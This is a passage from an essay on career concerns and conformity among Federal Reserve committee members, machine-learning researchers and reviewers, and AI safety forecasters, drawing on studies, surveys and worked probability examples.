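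Publicity can also encourage dissent. Gilat Levy's 2007 model assumes that members know their own ability. In the model, they contradict the conventional view more often when their votes are public, because doing so looks confident. When votes are secret, members still care about their reputations, since outsiders judge them by what the committee decides. They then lean toward the decision that the voting rule favours, such as keeping things as they are if change needs a large majority.

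### Fewer voiced disagreements

The committee's formal votes can't show which prediction is right, because members nearly always vote together. Iaryczower, Lopez Moctezuma and Moscariello (2026), in *Career Concerns in Collective Decision-Making*, compared the votes with the discussions before them. Between 1970 and 2008, 22 percent of the recommendations members voiced differed from the final decision, but members dissented in only 7 percent of formal votes.

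In *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent*, Meade and Stasavage (2008) studied what members said at 72 meetings from 1989 to 1997. Meade had read the transcripts and noted whether each member accepted Greenspan's proposed interest rate or wanted a higher or lower one. Members voiced less dissent after 1993. In an earlier version of the paper, Meade and Stasavage (2004) report this decline for both the interest rate and the "bias", the committee's leaning about future policy.

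Iaryczower and colleagues found a similar decline in their longer record of 347 meetings. Before the change, governors disagreed with the chair 29 percent of the time. Afterwards, the rate of disagreement fell by about 10 percentage points for governors and about 4 for regional presidents, allowing for economic conditions.

Members may have disagreed less because there was less to disagree about in the economy. They may also have moved their arguments outside the meetings. Lawrence Meyer, the forecaster who became a governor, recalled that Greenspan would visit each governor in the week before a meeting and explain which way he was leaning. Greenspan could do this more easily with governors, who worked in the same place, than with regional presidents. That would fit the larger fall in governors' disagreement, although nobody recorded those conversations.

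### Comparing newcomers with veterans

Hansen and colleagues looked for a change that the economy couldn't explain. Since career concerns weaken with experience, publicity should affect newcomers more than veterans. Lawrence Roos, a former president of the St. Louis bank, had similarly said of his colleagues that a young president with a career ahead of him and a family to feed was more moderate in opposing the governors.

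They used the difference-in-differences method, as in the study of analysts' awards, to compare newcomers with veterans. The comparison covered the 19 people who were members when the news broke and followed them for up to four years before and after.

They also separated two parts of each meeting. In the economic discussion, members presented views they had spent weeks preparing, and Greenspan said little. In the policy discussion, he proposed an interest rate first and the others had to react.

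To measure what people talked about, Hansen and colleagues used a program that groups words into topics when they tend to occur in the same remarks. The program doesn't use the words' meanings, but many of its 40 topics were easy to recognise, such as inflation or trade. They could then calculate how much of each member's contribution to a meeting went to each topic. They used Meade's notes to identify the topics that dissenters tended to raise, and from these they estimated how likely a member was to be going along with Greenspan.

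In policy discussions after 1993, members on average spoke 30 percent more words but made 16 percent fewer statements and asked 29 percent fewer questions. They seemed to be reading speeches instead of talking to each other. Editing may explain some of the change, because the staff also began to edit the transcripts lightly and may have removed brief interruptions.

The table shows how newcomers changed compared with colleagues who had 20 more years at the Federal Reserve. Each figure is a percentage of the average before the change.

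| | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers mentioned | +48% | +78% |
| Statements made | −6% | −34% |
| Questions asked | −3% | −52% |
| Concentration on a few topics | −5% | +9% |
| Estimated chance of not dissenting | not measured | +3.5% |

In the economic discussion, only the figure for numbers mentioned is statistically significant, but by other measures newcomers referred more to data and covered topics that differed more from their colleagues'. All the figures for the policy discussion are significant. Hansen and colleagues conclude that publicity made newcomers prepare more for the economic discussion and conform more in the policy discussion.

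The evidence for preparation is weaker than it looks. Hansen and colleagues checked their method by repeating the analysis as if the change had come in October 1990. In the economic discussion, newcomers' use of numbers then appeared to rise by 47.5 percent compared with veterans', almost exactly as much as after the real change. They attributed this result to noise because the estimate was too imprecise to be statistically significant. But if the method can produce so large a difference when nothing changed, a similar difference after the real change is weak evidence of preparation. The increase in the policy discussion is more convincing, because the analysis with the false date showed a decrease there.

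The direct evidence on dissent is also fragile. The difference of 3.5 percent is small, and it isn't statistically significant when Meade and Stasavage's own record of dissent replaces the computer's estimate. The number of questions fell much more. Newcomers may have asked fewer because they feared looking ignorant, or because they had prepared better and had less to ask.

### Did the advice get better?

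If newcomers prepared more but spoke less freely, their colleagues could have learned either more or less from them. Hansen and colleagues tried to find out which by measuring each member's influence. A member counts as influential if others later take up the topics she raised, and more so if those others are themselves influential. Google's PageRank similarly ranks a web page higher if highly ranked pages link to it.

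By this measure, newcomers gained influence compared with veterans. Their influence on Greenspan at the next meeting rose by 2 to 12 percent, depending on how the researchers measured similarity between topics. Hansen and colleagues infer that the gain from preparation outweighed the loss from conformity.

But a conformist can also score well on this test. If a newcomer keeps to the topics Greenspan favours, and he returns to them at the next meeting, she will appear to have influenced him. A second result is less open to this objection. Newcomers had become less like their colleagues in what they said during the economic discussion, and their remarks there also became a better guide, by 2 to 7 percent, to what the whole committee discussed later the same day.

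Iaryczower and colleagues built a model of the committee to estimate how often members recommended the right policy. The model assumes that members want to look unbiased as well as able. Regional presidents usually favoured higher interest rates than governors did, and publicity brought the two groups closer together. In the model, publicity improves recommendations overall because the benefit of members suppressing their own leanings outweighs the harm from conformity. Recommendations improve in recessions but get worse in booms. Nobody can observe which recommendation was right, so the estimate depends on how accurate the model is.

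Once the transcripts were going to be public, regional presidents responded more to unemployment in their own regions. A president whose region had unemployment three points below the national rate typically wanted an interest rate 0.14 points above the one the committee adopted, while a president whose region was about three points above the national rate wanted one 0.14 points below. No such clear pattern appears in the years when the transcripts were secret. The presidents may have been trying partly to impress the local directors who appoint them, and the model suggests that this made policy errors more likely when regions' economies diverged.

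### Changing one's mind in public

A public record can also discourage committee members from acting on what they learn from colleagues. In *How Transparency Kills Information Aggregation*, Sebastian Fehrler and Niall Hughes (2018) modelled committees that talk first and then vote. When the talk is private, members pool what they know and vote for whatever the combined evidence favours. When it is public, each member votes for what her own information first suggested, even if the others have convinced her that it was wrong, because changing position would reveal that she had little confidence in it.

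Suppose one member of a committee of three has a signal that is right 90 percent of the time, and the other two have signals that are right 60 percent of the time. Her evidence outweighs theirs combined, so the committee should always follow her, and it would then be right 90 percent of the time. If each member votes according to her own signal, the majority is right only 79 percent of the time.

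In Fehrler and Hughes's laboratory experiment, publicity did make committees worse at combining their information, although participants revealed more than the theory predicted. In the model, members stubbornly stick to what they said earlier, so they may end up disagreeing with everyone else. This is nearly the opposite of conformity, even though economists often cite the experiment as evidence of it.

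### When to attach names

Publicity seems to do the most good when members have prepared their statements and the most harm when they are still working out what they think. The Bank of England's rate-setting committee debates freely on one day and reads out prepared explanations on the next. In 2015 the Bank committed to publishing transcripts of the second day only, after an eight-year delay. Kevin Warsh had reviewed the Bank's practice in 2014, and Ellen Meade now expects him to seek more open debate at the Federal Reserve too, according to Hays's interview with her, *Meade Wonders If Warsh's 2014 BOE Study Could Presage Changes*.

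When advice is fully anonymous, listeners can't check the adviser's record or allow for her interests. Anonymity also doesn't guarantee candour, as the surveys of economists showed. The same choice between signed and unsigned opinions arises with AI risk.

Lukyanov and Salakhov (2026), in *Anonymous Accountability*, propose keeping the names on the advice and hiding only who has which conflict of interest. For example, ten experts might vote on a new drug, each with a financial or professional reason to prefer one answer. An auditor then announces that five had reason to prefer approval and five rejection. If seven voted to approve, at least two must have voted against their own interest, which suggests that they had good evidence. They prove that, for any given behaviour by the experts, the public can learn as much about the drug from this count as from a full list of each expert's interest.

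The count also gives experts a stronger reason to follow their evidence. If the public knows that an expert has ties to the manufacturer, it will partly excuse a mistaken vote for approval, so she risks less by casting one. In a large panel where almost everyone follows their leaning, an expert's reputation gains four times as much from following contrary evidence under complete secrecy as under a full list, and five times as much under a count. The count does better than secrecy because the public can see that somebody voted against their leaning and gives some of the credit to each expert who might have done so.

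This theory has not been tested yet, and its model assumes that the experts don't talk to each other before voting. The experts may still all follow their leanings if everyone expects them to. The method would be hard to apply to the Federal Reserve's regional presidents, because everybody knows which region each one represents.

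## Machine-learning researchers: what careers reward in choosing and judging research

A researcher expresses her opinion mostly by deciding what to work on. Suppose a machine-learning researcher can either improve a popular method or try an unusual one. The state is whether the unusual method will work, her private signal is a few promising early experiments, and the prior is the field's general doubt about the method. She is herding for the sake of her reputation if she thinks the unusual method is the better bet but works on the popular one because it will look better to whoever decides her career.

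### Who judges researchers, and when

A machine-learning researcher's first evaluators are the reviewers at a few large conferences, which matter more than journals in this field. Hiring committees then look at the papers those reviewers accepted. According to *Beyond Journals* (2026), a study of Hungarian computer science, young researchers mainly need journal articles to succeed in Hungary, but for an international career they need papers at the highest-ranked conferences, preferably as first author. One computing researcher interviewed for *Everyone Else Does It* (2025) said that getting a job takes three or more papers from top conferences. For software engineering, *SE Research is a Complex Ecosystem* (2026) gives a figure of ten good papers and describes a feedback loop in which applicants who think employers count papers write more of them.

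Evaluators usually make these judgements long before anyone knows whether a research direction was a good choice. Reviewers decide within months, and citations build up over a year or more. But Klinger, Mateos-Garcia and Statholoupoulos (2020), in *A narrowing of AI research?*, point out that many of the key ideas behind deep learning date from the 1950s and 1980s, and nobody could use them at scale until the 2010s. The growth forecaster's evaluator could compare her forecast with the outcome, but a hiring committee mostly has to rely on what other people think of a researcher's work. Record scores on standard tests are an exception because others can check them quickly, which favours methods that raise such scores soon.

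Companies and investors judge researchers too. A company can see whether a method improves its products, but an investor may have to decide before there is a product.

### Why employers count papers

Reviewers' decisions are only a rough guide to quality. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, has twice sent some of its submissions to two independent committees. According to *The Review Lottery* (2026), the committees disagreed on 25.9 percent of the papers in 2014 and 23.0 percent in 2021. The conference accepted about a quarter of submissions in 2021, and two committees choosing at random at that rate would have disagreed on about 38 percent, so reviewers do detect something. But Su, Collina and colleagues note in *How to Find Fantastic AI Papers* (2025) that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers accepted in 2021.

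An employer therefore has good reason to want several papers. Suppose an able researcher gets 40 percent of her papers accepted, a less able one gets 20 percent, and an applicant is equally likely to be either. An applicant whose only submission was accepted then has a 67 percent chance of being the able type, and one with three acceptances from three submissions has an 89 percent chance.

But employers may not know how many papers an applicant submitted. A less able researcher who submits 15 will have three accepted on average, as many as an able one who submits seven or eight. *Position* (2025), a critique of the AI conference system, estimates that AI faculty each publish more than 4.5 papers a year, over twice the rate in other areas of computer science. Researchers under pressure to publish that much may choose projects they can finish quickly, popular or not.

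### What researchers know about their own work

Boldness could signal a fund manager's ability only if managers knew something about their own ability. Machine-learning researchers seem to know which of their papers are best. Su and colleagues asked authors with several submissions to the 2023 ICML conference to rank them, and 1,342 did. Over 16 months, authors' top-ranked accepted papers received 27 citations on average and their lowest-ranked ones 14. When the same authors' papers were sorted by final review score, the highest-scoring papers averaged 26 citations and the lowest-scoring ones 18, a difference that was not statistically significant. But authors may have promoted their favourite papers more, which would increase citations regardless of quality.

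They are much worse at predicting what reviewers will do. Rastogi, Stelmakh and colleagues (2022) surveyed authors at NeurIPS 2021 for *How do Authors' Perceptions of their Papers Compare with Co-authors' Perceptions*. The median author gave her paper a 70 percent chance of acceptance, even though the survey included the usual rate of about 21 percent. Predictions above 35 percent were unrelated to the results. Reviewers couldn't see the answers, so authors had little reason to exaggerate, and most were probably sincerely overconfident. Overconfidence could lead some researchers to take unusual risks that they would avoid if they judged their own work more accurately.

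In 7 percent of responses, authors expected the better of two papers to do worse with reviewers. The survey probably understates how often doing the best research seems to conflict with getting published, since a researcher who expects reviewers to dislike an idea may never write it up.

### Safe papers and long shots

Submissions to NeurIPS rose from 3,240 in 2017 to 21,575 in 2025. Conferences accept a quarter to a third of submissions but select only one or two in a hundred for a talk. Citations are even more unequal. Among the ICML papers that Su and colleagues followed, the average was about 15 citations, half had four or fewer, and one had 979.

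The best project for a researcher depends on which reward she needs. Suppose reviewers' scores for her safe projects average 6, with a standard deviation of 1, while scores for her unusual projects average 5.5, with a standard deviation of 2. A paper needs a score of 5.5 to be accepted and 9 to win a prize.

| | Safe projects | Unusual projects |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that one paper is accepted | 69% | 50% |
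| Chance of at least three acceptances from four papers | 64% | 31% |
| Chance of at least one prize from four papers | 0.5% | 15% |

A student who needs three papers to get a job should choose safe projects, while a professor with a permanent post who wants a prize should choose unusual ones, even if they agree about which method is more promising. A weaker researcher has a reason to choose unusual projects even if she only wants an ordinary acceptance. If her safe projects average 4.5 and her unusual ones 4, with the same standard deviations as before, her chance of acceptance is 16 percent with a safe project and 23 percent with an unusual one.

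### Are researchers converging?

Klinger and colleagues analysed AI preprints, which researchers post online before or without formal publication. They found that the diversity of topics had stopped growing and that research involving companies was less diverse and more influential than academic research.

Later data show a much larger shift. Khanbayov and Kurban (2026), in *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research*, studied 80,814 papers that five leading conferences accepted between 2017 and 2025. The share of papers with "language model" among their keywords rose from under 4 percent in 2022 to about 19 percent in 2025. The share on diffusion models, which are widely used to generate images, rose from about 1.5 to 11 percent. The number of papers on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, grew almost ninefold, but their share was about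 6 percent in both 2017 and 2025. *Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (2026) also describes computer science as converging on deep learning and generative AI, while physics and mathematics papers remained as varied after 2022 as before.

These counts may overstate how much researchers' interests have converged. Someone who studied translation in 2019 and now studies it with a language model is asking the same question under a new keyword. The popular topics also contain new ones, such as *retrieval-augmented generation*, in which a model looks up documents before it answers. Papers written with a language model's help also have titles and abstracts closer to the centre of their topics, according to *LLM assisted writing deserves empirical evaluation* (2026), but a paper with conventional wording can still contain a new idea.

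Khanbayov and Kurban advise researchers to choose new topics that are growing fast at several conferences. Of the 71 topics that met their criteria in 2022, 19 had at least tripled their annual number of papers by 2025, twice the success rate for all the topics they tested. If researchers follow this advice because growth is evidence of promise, their herding is statistical rather than reputational.

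### How unusual papers fare in review

Reviewers could push researchers toward popular topics by scoring papers on those topics higher. Fan Huang (2026), in *Catalyst Papers in Artificial Intelligence Research*, examined 36,113 submissions to the ICLR conference from 2017 to 2025 and estimated how disruptive each paper was from its citations. A paper counted as highly disruptive if the research that followed it differed greatly from the research it drew on.

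Review scores had practically no correlation with disruptiveness, and rejected papers were as disruptive on average as accepted ones. But papers on fashionable topics, such as text-to-video generation and diffusion models, scored higher than their disruptiveness would suggest. Papers on quantum machine learning and safe reinforcement learning scored lower than theirs would suggest, as did papers that connected separate topics. Papers that came before a topic's rapid growth were not clearly underrated, so reviewers don't seem to penalise every kind of originality.

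Huang's measure gives low marks to important papers that develop an existing line of work. One prizewinning paper on diffusion models, for example, ranked only at the 26th percentile. Reviewers may have scored such papers highly because the research was good, rather than because it was fashionable.

Huang reports that 71 percent of rejected submissions never reappeared on a preprint site or at another indexed venue. The true figure may be lower, because authors often change a paper's title before trying again. The analysis of disruptiveness depends on citations, so it leaves out many of the papers that never reappeared, along with any unusual ideas in them.

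Jung, Pyeon and Heo (2025) found in *What Drives Paper Acceptance?* that papers were more likely to be accepted if they were clearly written and their reviewers resolved disagreements. This may put an unusual paper at a disadvantage if reviewers disagree about it.

### Do reviewers follow each other?

Reviewers also have reputations to protect, since the senior researchers who oversee them can see how they judge papers. *Insights from the ICLR Peer Review and Rebuttal Process* (Kargaran, Nikeghbal and colleagues, 2025) compares reviewers' scores from 2024 and 2025 before and after authors replied to the reviews. Disagreement between reviewers fell by 9 or 10 percent overall and by more than 40 percent for papers chosen for talks. A reviewer's first score and the other reviewers' scores were the best predictors of whether she would change her score.

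A reviewer may have changed her score because the authors or the other reviewers made a good argument. The large fall in disagreement about the best papers also comes partly from how the conference selects them. Suppose two papers each receive an 8 from one reviewer and a 5 from another. If the reviewer who gave the first paper a 5 later raises her score to 8, that paper is more likely to be chosen for a talk. The selected papers will then show more convergence even if reviewers are no more inclined to agree about good papers than about others.

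Stelmakh, Rastogi and colleagues (2020) avoided this problem in an experiment at ICML 2020, reported in *A Large Scale Randomized Controlled Trial on Herding in Peer-Review Discussions*. For each of 1,544 papers, they randomly chose whether to ask the most or the least favourable reviewer to open the discussion. If reviewers followed the first speaker, papers assigned a favourable opener should have been accepted more often. The conference accepted 21 percent of those papers and 25 percent of the others, a difference that was not statistically significant.

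Reviewers in both groups moved toward the average of the initial scores. They had all written their reviews before the discussion began, so the first speaker may have had little left to reveal. The experiment changed who spoke first but not what anyone had to gain by agreeing, so it is weak evidence about career concerns.

### Universities and companies

Older evidence suggests that academic AI research was less conventional than company research, even though academics depend heavily on reviewers. This counts against the idea that reviewers are the main cause of conformity. Liang, Zhuang and colleagues (2024), in *The complementary contributions of academia and industry to AI research*, studied conference papers from 1995 to 2020 and measured each paper's novelty by how unusually its references combined earlier work. In 2020 the median score for academic teams was 2.8 times that for company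 teams. Company teams' papers from 2015 were 74 percent more likely than academic teams' to be among the most cited, and in 2022 company teams produced 25 leading models while academic teams produced two.

Liang and colleagues note that some academics turn to other problems because they lack the computing power to compete with companies, so their unusual work may not be a sign of boldness. Companies have commercial reasons to concentrate on methods they can use soon. The comparison of novelty ends before the surge in language models, so the gap between academics and companies may have changed.

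### Exaggerated claims

If attention goes mostly to record results, researchers also have a reason to overstate theirs. Klinger and colleagues cite a warning by Zachary Lipton and Jacob Steinhardt that pressure to beat existing records was creating "troubling trends" in AI scholarship. But inflated results can appear even if everyone is honest. Suppose many teams test useless changes to a model, and random error in their measurements has a standard deviation of one point. If teams write up only gains of more than one point, about 16 percent of them would report a gain, and the average reported gain would be 1.5 points, even though repeating the tests would show no gain on average.

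To detect deliberate exaggeration, a study would have to compare a paper's claims with everything its authors tried. Researchers who publicly dismiss the dominant method are even harder to assess. They may attract attention, as some pessimistic economists do in the press, but conference records don't show how much attention they gained or whether they believed what they said.

### What would count as herding

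Researchers may crowd into a topic for reasons unrelated to looking able. Deep learning became practical partly because companies had developed fast graphics chips for video games. It worked, which was a good reason to use it, and its success attracted investment that paid for more data and computing power, making the method still more attractive. Companies also sponsor free software for deep learning, so newcomers can start sooner than they could with a neglected method.

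Klinger and colleagues also describe economic models in which researchers neglect alternatives because they would have to do the work of exploring them while others shared the benefit. In another model, firms race for quick discoveries instead of pursuing more valuable long-term ones. Neither explanation requires anyone to hide their opinion. The risk that rivals will publish first limits crowding into popular topics. Researchers interviewed for *Everyone Else Does It* described this fear.

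A direct test would compare what researchers choose when their careers depend on the choice and when they don't, with the same money, equipment and evidence. None of the studies above makes this comparison. For example, a funder could ask young researchers to rank their ideas privately by scientific value, then give them all the same grant and computing power but guarantee a randomly chosen group a job afterwards. If those without the guarantee more often dropped their first choice for a more popular topic, career concerns would be the likely reason. Similarly, a conference could hide the names of randomly chosen reviewers from the senior researchers overseeing them and see whether those reviewers were less likely to move toward their colleagues' scores.

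## AI safety researchers and forecasters of AI: conformity or strategic dissent?

Hiring committees usually judge a machine-learning researcher's choice of topic before anyone knows whether it was a good one. People who forecast the dangers of AI may wait for an outcome that never comes. AI safety researchers study how to keep advanced AI systems from causing serious harm, and people often ask them for two numbers. One is the year when AI will be able to do most human work, which researchers call a *timeline*. The other is the probability, often by 2100, that AI will lead to human extinction or permanently take control away from people.

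The probability of an AI catastrophe is much harder to check than a timeline, which can turn out wrong within a few years. A 40-year-old researcher who puts the probability of catastrophe by 2100 at 20 percent will have retired long before then, and a single outcome would be little evidence of whether 20 percent was right. If the catastrophe is extinction, nobody will be left to credit or blame forecasters. Colleagues, employers, funders and the public therefore have to judge the researcher in some other way.

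### Judging without an outcome

Suppose, as with Ann and Ben, that half of experts are able and get signals that are right 90 percent of the time, while the rest get signals that are right 50 percent of the time. An expert says that the risk from AI is either high or low, and the evaluator trusts her to report her signal. He will never see the outcome, but he is already 80 percent sure that the risk is high. He will put the chance that she is able at 60 percent if she says "high" and 34 percent if she says "low".

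When no outcome will show who was right, an evaluator who is 80 percent sure that the risk from AI is high will think better of an expert who says it is high, and an evaluator who is 80 percent sure that it is low will think better of one who says it is low. The expert's own signal doesn't change the reputation she can expect from either answer, so everyone who faces the same evaluator gains from giving the same answer. An evaluator who realises this learns nothing from that answer. An economist's growth forecast, by contrast, can be checked against the outcome. If her signal points to high growth, she thinks high growth more likely, so she has more to gain from a high forecast than a colleague with a low signal does.

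Colleagues who have studied the question themselves can judge an expert a little better. Suppose everyone starts with even odds, and a colleague has an independent signal that is right 70 percent of the time. The expert's honest answer will match the colleague's signal 58 percent of the time. She can then expect a reputation of 0.50 if she is honest and 0.47 if she lies. If the colleague could see the outcome, she could still expect 0.50 from honesty but only 0.31 from lying.

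A slight lean in opinion is enough to outweigh such a small penalty. If her colleague's signal is the only thing that can contradict her, she will report honestly only when the shared estimate is between about 47 and 53 percent, rather than between 30 and 70 percent as before.

The models therefore predict conformity, but the direction depends on the audience.

| Who judges her | What they can see | What she is tempted to do |
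|---|---|---|
| Colleagues who mostly fear a catastrophe | Whether she agrees with them | Raise her estimate |
| Colleagues who mostly think the danger is hype | Whether she agrees with them | Lower her estimate |
| A company that sells AI | Whether her remarks cause trouble | Say less in public |
| Journalists and their readers | Whose view is most striking | Exaggerate in either direction |
| Users of forecasting websites | Her record on questions already settled | Be accurate about next year, with little to restrain her about 2100 |

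Dissent is also a weaker sign of ability here than it was for fund managers, because no one can catch a bluff about the year 2100 in time to fire the person who made it. Less able people can therefore imitate a bold expert for as long as they like.

### Whose timelines are they?

Clarke (2022) suspected in *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* that many people who state a timeline have not worked one out themselves. He thought that everyone's knowledge might come from the same ten or so people, even though they treated each other's views as independent. People would then be too confident, and groups of friends might converge on a date for no good reason.

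Suppose 90 people each repeat the timeline of one of ten forecasters, whose errors are independent and equally large. If each forecaster has nine followers, the average of the 90 answers is as accurate as the average of ten independent answers. If one forecaster has 36 followers and the others have six each, the average is only as accurate as that of five independent answers.

In October 2022, 91 users of the EA Forum and LessWrong, two websites where people discuss AI risk, answered a survey about whom they deferred to on AI timelines. The two most common answers, each given at least twice as often as any other, were the respondents themselves and Ajeya Cotra, who had written a long report on the subject for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. Daniel Kokotajlo, Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Holden Karnofsky came next. The organisers grouped Cotra, Christiano and Karnofsky together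 because their views seemed to rest on similar assumptions, so even the people named most often were not fully independent.

Anyone could take part in the survey, and the organisers didn't ask how much weight respondents gave each name. The answer "myself" is also hard to interpret. One respondent later admitted they had perhaps been too eager to claim an independent view, when much of it came from spending time with a particular group and picking up its beliefs. A reader of the results said it is "cool" in these circles to have your own view. If so, reputation gives people a reason to copy others' views and present them as their own.

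Deferring is often sensible for someone with no time to study the question, and it needn't involve reputation. It causes trouble when a reader counts the same evidence twice. Suppose three forecasters have equally good evidence, pointing to 2030, 2040 and 2050. If each publishes only what her own evidence suggests, the average is 2040. If they publish in turn and each takes account of the evidence behind the earlier forecasts, they will say 2030, 2035 and 2040. A reader who averages those forecasts gets 2035, giving the first forecaster's evidence 61 percent of the weight and the third's 11 percent. He should use only the last forecast, which already combines all the evidence, but he rarely knows which forecasts drew on earlier ones.

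Some forecasters now try to prevent herding. In a comment on Toby Ord's *Broad Timelines*, an essay about uncertainty over when AI will transform the world, one forecaster gives a 25 percent chance that AI will fully automate AI research within two and a half years and a 50 percent chance within five. The forecaster says that, "to avoid deference cascades", these numbers are closer to a view formed without deferring to others. After deferring, the forecaster's median would be somewhat later and the range of dates a bit wider.

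This is a mild form of anti-herding, but it need not mislead anyone because the commenter has disclosed it. The commenter also couldn't fully separate their own view from those of other forecasters, because it came partly from talking to many of them.

### Polls of people who read the same things

A later poll shows how hard it is to tell whether a group's opinions are independent. In February 2026, the organisers of an upcoming summit on existential risk surveyed the people they had invited, and 59 agreed to have their answers published. The median probability of human extinction or permanent disempowerment before 2100 was 25 percent, and the median year by which respondents gave AI an even chance of being able to do over 90 percent of jobs was 2033. 73 percent wanted the field to devote more resources to the danger that people will use AI to seize power.

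One critic objected that the organisers had invited people partly because they belonged to a particular intellectual circle, had given them a reading list with memos by its prominent members, and had then reported that leaders of the field agreed. Several of the memos argued for more work on human takeovers. An organiser replied that attendees' votes soon decided which memos were prominent, and that many people had probably answered before reading them, though the organiser lacked full data on this.

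The objection applies most clearly to the question about resources, which the memos discussed directly. One could easily test it by comparing the answers people gave before and after opening the reading list. The guests' estimates of the probability of catastrophe ranged from 5 to 95 percent, so their reading had not made them agree about that.

Selection affects all the answers. Someone who expects powerful AI in 2090 has less reason to work on its dangers and is unlikely to become a leader in the field. Respondents may therefore agree on early dates even if they have not influenced one another.

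### Signed and unsigned answers

If researchers adjust their stated opinions to suit an audience, their answers should change when nobody knows who gave them. In May 2021, Rob Bensinger of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an organisation known for its pessimism about AI, sent a survey to about 117 people who worked on long-term AI risk. He asked how likely it was that AI systems would fail to do what the people deploying them wanted, and that this would make the future drastically worse than it could have been. Of the 44 who replied, 27 named their employer and 17 did not. Bensinger removed all personal names before publishing the answers.

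| Respondents | Number | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Named MIRI as employer | 5 | 80% |
| Named another employer | 22 | 28% |
| Named no employer | 17 | 45% |

People who left out their employer gave higher estimates than those who named an employer other than MIRI. That would make sense if researchers at more conventional organisations feared sounding alarmist. But some of the 17 who gave no employer may have worked at MIRI. If five or six did, and answered as their colleagues had, the rest could have averaged 28 percent and the difference would disappear. This is quite possible, since Bensinger sent the survey to 17 people at MIRI.

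The comparison with all 27 respondents who named an employer is even less striking, because their average estimate was about 37 percent. Respondents also chose whether to name their employer. Some may have withheld the name because their estimates were high, which would be an effect of reputation, or the most private people may just happen to be the most worried.

Other evidence is mixed. One forecaster, commenting on Bensinger's survey results, recalled quoting unusually low probabilities to people who might be put off by high ones, and noticing it only afterwards. The same forecaster had felt uneasy about answering 65 percent in an earlier, probably anonymous survey because respected colleagues might say 10. Yet three earlier anonymous surveys on somewhat similar questions all produced lower estimates than Bensinger's, so anonymity alone doesn't explain why his were high. Respondents also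 knew that Bensinger thought the risk was high, which may have pushed their answers up.

In another survey from about the same time, the median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI among 75 respondents was 10 percent. Its organisers had approached a broader set of institutions, and only one respondent named MIRI. The organisers also offered a list of answers with 14 options below 10 percent and two above 90, which may have made low answers seem more normal.

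A better test would randomly assign people to sign their answers or leave them unsigned. If estimates varied as much as they did in the February 2026 poll, the organisers would need about 90 people in each group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a difference of ten percentage points. Each group would then be more than twice as large as Bensinger's whole sample.

### What laboratory staff can say

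Many of the people who know most about advanced AI work for the companies that build it. In October 2026, some researchers at Google DeepMind in Britain found that their contracts barred them for life from criticising the company. According to IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism*, they checked their contracts after Sofia Liguori, an engineer who had resigned over the company's military work, described the clause to the BBC. Dozens of staff discussed it on an internal messaging platform.

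A Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who left, and a spokesperson said that new contracts would no longer restrict criticism after employment. Existing contracts did not change. British law already voids any term that would stop a worker from making certain public-interest disclosures, but one employee thought the clause was meant to intimidate people even if no court would enforce it. NDTV's *Google AI Staff Want Freedom To Warn Public About Risks* reports that two current employees talked to *The Washington Post* about the clause only on condition of anonymity.

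A contract clause that discourages researchers from criticizing their company makes their silence harder to interpret. Suppose half of a company's researchers are worried about its work, and 60 percent of the worried ones would say so in public if they were free to. A silent researcher then has a 29 percent chance of being worried. If the clause reduces the share of worried researchers who speak out to 5 percent, that chance rises to 49 percent, so her silence is hardly evidence of whether she is worried. A company therefore has a reason to let its researchers speak if it wants the public to find their silence reassuring.

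Most pressure to conform is probably informal. In an online debate in 2025, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind predicted that an employee who used interviews to call for a halt to AI development would keep her job but lose permission to give interviews. The researcher also feared that senior managers would come to see safety staff as troublemakers and stop listening to them. A former OpenAI employee recalled being vaguely afraid to speak publicly while working there, even when losing the job would hardly have mattered. But an Anthropic employee reported having suffered little for arguing internally for a worldwide moratorium.

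The DeepMind researcher's motive goes beyond career concerns, since someone who keeps quiet to retain influence also cares what the company decides about safety. Critics replied that the public and politicians see such people acting calm and conclude that the situation is under control. The two sides disagreed partly about facts, such as whether managers listen to discreet staff and whether a few more public warnings would change any politician's mind. The researcher also disagreed with the critics' assumption that a ban was the best policy to push for, so not all of the silence was concealment.

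Companies have rules against punishing people who raise concerns. OpenAI publishes its policy. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), AIWI, a non-profit that campaigns for protection for AI employees, called the latest version the most comprehensive among the leading AI companies. But an insider quoted in *Call on AI Companies: Publish Your Whistleblowing Policies* expected official complaints to bring "subtle, indirect consequences" rather than dismissal. A company can forbid dismissals more easily than it can stop managers from leaving critics out of important meetings.

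Surveys could show how common such fears are. *AI Workers Are Staying Silent on Safety in Meetings* (Mousicos, 2026) reports a survey by Movchan Agency in which 82 percent of AI workers said they had kept quiet about a concern in an internal meeting because raising it felt professionally risky. Asked why, 42 percent mentioned fear of being blacklisted in the industry and 40 percent fear of losing shares in the company. The question covered doubts about capability and accuracy as well as safety, so 82 percent is not the share who hid worries about safety. People who have kept quiet are also more likely to answer a survey about it, so the figure means little unless the survey sampled staff at random.

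AIWI has designed a more careful survey with Coventry University, asking employees of six leading AI companies about barriers to speaking up, and plans to publish a report. Respondents don't have to name their company. This protects them but makes it harder to confirm that they are insiders, so the survey includes questions on industry trivia that an outsider would probably get wrong.

### Twelve hundred signatures

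In the 2025 debate, the researcher at Google DeepMind doubted that even 50 lab employees would publicly ask everyone, including their own company, to stop. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic called for a collective slowdown in a letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, according to Clubic's *Comment les chercheurs de Google se battent pour révéler au monde*. They asked for less than a halt, but this was still far more dissent than the researcher had expected.

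Dissent is safer when researchers sign a letter together, because an employer can easily sideline one critic but not a large part of its research staff. Each signature also makes the next one safer, so the total can depend on small accidents. The sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrated this in 1978 with a crowd of 100 people, and his example also applies to a letter. If one person will sign alone, another will sign once one other person has, a third once two have, and so on, then all 100 sign. But if the second person waits for two signatures, the letter gets only one, even though only one person's willingness to sign has changed.

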